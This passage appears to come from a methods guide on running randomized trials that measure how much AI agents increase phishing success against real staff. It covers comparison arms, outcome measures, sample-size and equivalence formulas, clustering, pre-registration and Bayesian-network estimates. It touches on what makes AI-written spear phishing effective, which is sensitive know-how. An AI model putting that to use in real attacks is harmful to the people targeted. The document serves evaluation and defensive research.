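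| Arm | Research | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | None | Ten messages by people, each sent to a tenth of the arm |
| Human expert | The agent's facts | Ten experts, with as many minutes per target as the agent takes |
| Agent | The agent's facts | The agent alone |
| Agent with review | The agent's facts | The agent, then a person who logs every change |

If the agent takes less than a minute, no person could match that speed, so the researchers would have to set a minimum time limit for the experts, such as ten minutes, and report it. Testing whether the agent also finds better facts would require a fifth arm, in which the experts do their own research.

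The arms of an evaluation should be about the same size. In Braunschweig, Czybik and colleagues compared 3,177 people who received AI spear phishing with only 264 similar people who received the AI's generic email. Splitting the same people equally would have narrowed the confidence interval for the difference by about two fifths.

Researchers calculate the difference within each band and then average the differences. In Braunschweig, AI spear phishing beat the AI's generic email by 5.1 percentage points among people with short profiles, 4.8 with medium ones and 0.7 with long ones. The bands were about equal in size, so the average gain is 3.5 points.

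For safety, a reviewer should check the messages in every arm against the same list of banned topics, and should be able to block messages but not edit them. If the reviewer blocks a message or the mail system rejects it, the intended recipient should stay in their arm and count as not deceived, because dropping these people could leave the arms with different kinds of people.

### What to count

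The main outcome should be an action closer to actual harm than clicking a link. The link can lead to a page that asks for a password, records only that someone typed one, and discards the text before it leaves the person's computer. For Ruth Keller, the finance system could hold any change to a supplier's bank details before it takes effect. The attack would count as a success if she entered the new account, but no money would move.

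Researchers should also record how many people report the message and how soon the first report arrives. If two attacks each get passwords from 5% of staff, but the security team hears about one within three minutes and the other after a day, the second is more dangerous.

Some outcomes require judgment, such as whether a person or security software opened a link, or whether a call to the helpdesk was a report or just a question. The people classifying these outcomes should therefore follow written rules and see the study arms only as coded letters until they have finished every case.

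### How many people?

The number of people needed in each arm to detect a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

For rates of 4% and 10%, the terms in square brackets are 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384 and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, which add up to 0.1284. Dividing by the squared difference, 0.06² = 0.0036, gives 35.7. Multiplying by 2.8² = 7.84 gives about 280 people per arm.

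| Rates to tell apart | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 4% and 10% | 280 |
| 2.7% and 6.8% | 420 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 |

The second row shows the effect of counting passwords instead of clicks, assuming that 68% of those who click then enter one, as in the Dutch ministry experiment. The third row shows how quickly the numbers grow when the difference is small.

Most trials of AI's effect on people are small. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), researchers discussed 16 studies, which had a median of 110 participants. A phishing trial of that size, with 55 people in each of two arms, could reliably detect a rise from a 4% success rate only if the new rate were about 21% or higher. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that reports state what a trial has the statistical power to show, especially when the sample is small.

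### Why "no significant difference" does not mean parity

If two methods have true success rates of 10% and 12%, a trial with 280 people per arm will find no significant difference about 88% of the time. A report that called the methods equally effective would be wrong, and in a campaign with a million targets the difference would amount to 20,000 victims. The mostly non-significant results of the cyberattack trial by Aguirre and colleagues need the same caution.

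To show that two methods are about equally effective, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then test whether the difference is smaller than that. If both methods succeed at rate p, each arm needs about:

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

For rates near 54% and a margin of 10 points, the required sample size is 8.56 × 0.497 / 0.01, or about 425 people per arm. The two methods count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within 10 points of zero. Requiring a 95% interval raises the sample size to about 520 per arm.

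Suppose 232 of 430 people click on the agent's emails and 228 of 430 click on the experts'. The difference is 0.9 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −4.7 to 6.5, so the methods are equivalent by this standard. Heiding's experiment had far too few participants to show equivalence this way.

The margin should depend on the base rate. A margin of 10 points may be tolerable when the experts' success rate is near 54%, but if their rate were 10%, an agent that fooled nobody could fall within the same margin. At that lower rate, a 2-point margin requires about 3,850 people in each arm.

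### Many messages, several writers

These formulas assume that each arm fairly represents its method, which a single generic email can't do. In the hospital trial, click rates varied so much between emails that choosing a different email could have changed the result more than adding thousands of recipients.

Suppose the true rates of generic messages average 4% and typically differ from that average by 3 percentage points (their standard deviation). A trial that needs to tell this average from an agent's 10% would then need these numbers:

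| Generic messages used | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough |
| 3 | 810 |
| 5 | 460 |
| 10 | 350 |

When an evaluation tests only one message of a given kind, adding recipients only makes the estimate for that message more precise. Czybik and colleagues used statistical tests that treat each recipient as an independent observation. These tests can provide strong evidence that AI spear phishing beat two particular emails, but not evidence of how it compares with generic phishing as a whole.

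Human experts vary, so the trial needs several of them, with recipients assigned to each at random. Although the agent writes a new message for every target, it is only one system, so the results apply to that system and not to AI in general.

### Colleagues who warn one another

If someone who receives a clumsy generic email warns their colleagues, the warning can put the agent's targets on guard too and make the agent look less effective than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of assignment to the way people influence each other. Here, that could mean assigning whole departments instead of individuals, with departments grouped by how much public information there is about their staff.

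Assigning whole departments to each arm, rather than individuals, requires more people because colleagues tend to behave alike. Researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people per department and ρ measures how similarly colleagues behave, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). With 20 people per department and an assumed ρ of 0.02, the design effect is 1.38, so a study that would otherwise need 280 people per arm needs about 390. If ρ is 0.05, it needs about 550. Researchers could estimate ρ more accurately using data from the organisation's earlier phishing simulations.

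A warning to the whole organisation can still affect the results. The researchers should send messages for all arms during the same hours, record when any such warning goes out, and plan a second analysis that counts only responses received before the warning.

The comparison between the agent and the experts determines the trial's size. Suppose both succeed about 10% of the time and the researchers want to show that they differ by less than 5 percentage points. The equivalence formula gives about 620 people per arm. Assigning whole departments to arms raises this to 850. Allowing for differences in skill among the ten experts, again with a standard deviation of 3 points, raises it to about 1,230. Four arms of that size need about 4,900 people, more than the 4,010 Braunschweig employees with public information, so several organisations might have to take part. At ten minutes per message,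 each expert would write for about 20 hours.

### Decisions to make before the first message

Researchers should publicly register their plan before the trial, including the main outcome, comparisons, margin and sample size, so that they can't pick a chance result as their main finding afterwards. A trial with four arms allows six pairwise comparisons, which makes 18 tests across three outcomes (clicks, passwords and reports). Even if all the attacks were equally effective, 18 independent tests would have about a 60% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level. The chance would be somewhat lower in practice because the tests overlap.

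For new claims about AI's effects, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%. That would cut the 60% to about 9%, but it requires 70% more people, or about 475 per arm to distinguish a 4% success rate from a 10% one. The stricter threshold makes sense for a headline claim that AI raises success, but less so for a warning to defenders, who may lose more by ignoring a real effect than by preparing for a false one.

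The plan also needs stopping rules. A team that checks the results five times and stops at the first significant difference has about a 14% chance of a false finding, instead of the intended 5%. It can keep the overall risk at 5% by requiring a p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect) below about 0.016 at each check. The team should also stop at once if recipients become distressed or start contacting a real supplier about the message, regardless of the results so far.

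Phishing trials should aim for statistical power because they produce a simple outcome for each of many targets, and decisions such as how much to spend on defences require a success rate. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for studies of AI's help to people, and that a rich description of how AI changes their behaviour is more useful. That view is reasonable for laboratory work, where a few volunteers do long tasks in different ways. In phishing trials, interviews and agent logs can still help explain the success rate.

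### Testing new models against the same comparator

Each time researchers test a new model, they also need to test human attackers under the same rules. Staff and defences change between rounds, so comparing the new model's success rate with the last one's does not show how much of the difference is due to the model.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 12% | 9% |
| Newest model | 8% | 10% |
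| Model's lead | −4 points | +1 point |

The newest model's success rate rose by only 2 points, but its lead over the experts grew by 5 points because staff had become more careful and the experts' rate fell by 3. To detect a 5-point change in the lead reliably, each arm would need about 1,100 people in each round, even without clustering.

It is hard to keep the human comparator fixed, because the team can't reuse old messages. The facts in them go out of date, and staff may recognise them. The team can keep the instructions and time limit the same, and replace only a few experts at a time. The experts also have to work from facts collected in the same way each time. If they used each new agent's research, better research would help both arms, and the comparison wouldn't measure the improvement.

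Including last year's model in each round would provide a second fixed point for comparison. Its version must not change, and interviewees in the study by Paskov and colleagues proposed stored snapshots of models, among other solutions. An open model that the researchers can keep is safer for this purpose, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

### When a full trial is impossible

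Some organisations can't run a trial, and nobody can yet run one on future models, so researchers have to combine partial evidence. Jackson and colleagues propose doing this with Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of the factors behind an outcome, with arrows showing which factors affect which and a table of probabilities for each factor. In their phishing example, the factors include an AI's command of language and the quality of email filters, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The example shows how the factors connect but gives no estimates.

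A smaller network with invented numbers shows how the method works. Suppose an agent profiles the right person 60% of the time and 80% of its emails get past the filter. Recipients give a password 10% of the time if the profile is right and 3% if it is wrong. The success rate is 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.03), or 5.8%. If a new test shows that profiles are right 90% of the time, the estimate rises to 7.4% without another phishing experiment. The network can also be used to calculate how many successes involved a correct profile, which is 83% under the original numbers.

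The estimate depends on which arrows the diagram includes as well as on the probabilities. This example has no arrow from profile quality to the filter, so it assumes that the filter stops emails based on good and bad profiles equally often. If that assumption is wrong, more precise probabilities will not correct the estimate.

Such a network treats expert opinion as if it were data. Suppose an expert expects a 20% click rate, and the researchers count that opinion as 10 clicks from 50 people. A pilot study then gets 6 clicks from 100 people. The combined estimate is 16 out of 150, or 10.7%. If the opinion had counted as only 10 observations, the estimate would be 7.3%. The weight given to the opinion is a judgment, so a report should show the result under several weights.

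The same evidence can also be counted twice in a network. Jackson and colleagues cite the 54% and 12% click rates from Heiding's experiment. Adding Microsoft's 54% as a separate source would count the same 26 volunteers again. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats such as phishing, and that no objective data exist for checking whether a network identifies intolerable risk correctly. Individual predictions are easier to check, because researchers could publish a network's predicted click rates before a trial and compare them with the results.

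**Expert elicitation** is a structured way to collect such opinions. Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts for the lowest and highest plausible value of each quantity, a best guess, and their confidence in the range. The experts then discussed their answers and gave a second set. This can expose some misunderstandings, but not all. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

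The process is also slow, so the nine experts covered only one ransomware scenario. A language model produced the phishing estimates based on AI performance in two sets of hacking tasks that do not test social engineering. In the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the experts', but some of its quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. The phishing estimates are therefore weak evidence, particularly about how many new attackers AI would attract.

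Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number when the inputs are this uncertain. Suppose AI adds between 1 and 6 clicks per 100 targets, 40 to 70% of those clicks yield a password, and 10 to 50% of the passwords are usable. Multiplying the low values gives 4 extra compromised accounts per 10,000 targets, and multiplying the high values gives 210. If the three inputs are independent, they are unlikely to all be low or all be high. Treating each range as a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale then gives a combined range of about 8 to 100 extra accounts per 10,000 targets.

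But the errors may not be independent, because an expert who overestimates one input may overestimate them all. If so, the range is closer to 4 to 210. Murray and colleagues allow for this by drawing all the values in each simulated case from the same expert. However the range is calculated, it can't account for a factor that everyone forgot.

### What every report should state

A report should be able to give its main result in one sentence. For Braunschweig it could read: among university employees with public information who expected a phishing exercise, emails researched and written by small AI models raised the click rate by about 3.6 percentage points (95% interval about 0 to 6) over one generic AI-written email. The rest of the report should state:

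- who the targets were, how the researchers chose them and what they knew in advance
- what the comparator was, including its facts, time, writers and number of messages
- the exact model version and tools, the dates, and every point at which a person stepped in
- whether the researchers assigned individuals or groups, and how many people they assigned, sent messages to and reached in each arm
- the main outcome, its denominator and how long counting lasted
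- the successes in each arm, and the difference with its confidence interval
- the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect, and the margin behind any claim of parity
- results for each generic message and each human writer
- how many people reported the attack, and whether warnings spread
- the money and human time spent per target
- every departure from the registered plan, and every planned outcome, including those that showed nothing
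- who paid for the study, and whether they sell protection against phishing
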